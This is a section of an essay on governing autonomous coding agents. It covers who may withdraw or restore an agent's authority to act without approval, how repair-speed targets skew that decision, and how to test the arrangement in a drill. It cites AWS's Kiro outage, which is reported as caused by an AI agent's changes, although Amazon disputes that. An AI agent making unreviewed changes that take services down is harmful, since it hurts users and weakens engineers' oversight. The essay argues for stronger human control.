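### Who decides

A team with a target for faster repair has a reason to let its agent keep acting without approval, and to blame a bad change on bad luck. The gateway should therefore apply the rules without waiting for anyone to report the problem. Any on-call engineer should also be able to make the agent's actions require approval again immediately, without asking a manager or proving that the agent is at fault.

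Restoring autonomy should require more than withdrawing it. The person who decides should be accountable for the service's reliability, but their pay and targets shouldn't depend on repair speed. They also need to see how much the approval step delays repairs, because someone whom the company blames for outages but never for delays might keep requiring approval indefinitely. In a small company, this person might be the product's owner or the head of engineering, with a developer from another team checking which changes count as wrong.

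*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that responsibility should go only to people who have real control. The person in charge needs access to the agent's records, permission to change its autonomy and time to review the evidence. The organization can test this by having that person use their own account to withdraw the agent's permissions during a drill.

AWS responded to the Kiro outage by making peer review mandatory, but it did not specify who counts as a peer, as The Stack points out. A colleague who shares the engineer's deadline may be no more willing to slow things down. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times, as quoted by The Decoder, that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", although Amazon disputes that AI caused them. An engineer who foresees such an outage should be able to restore the approval requirement for the agent that day.
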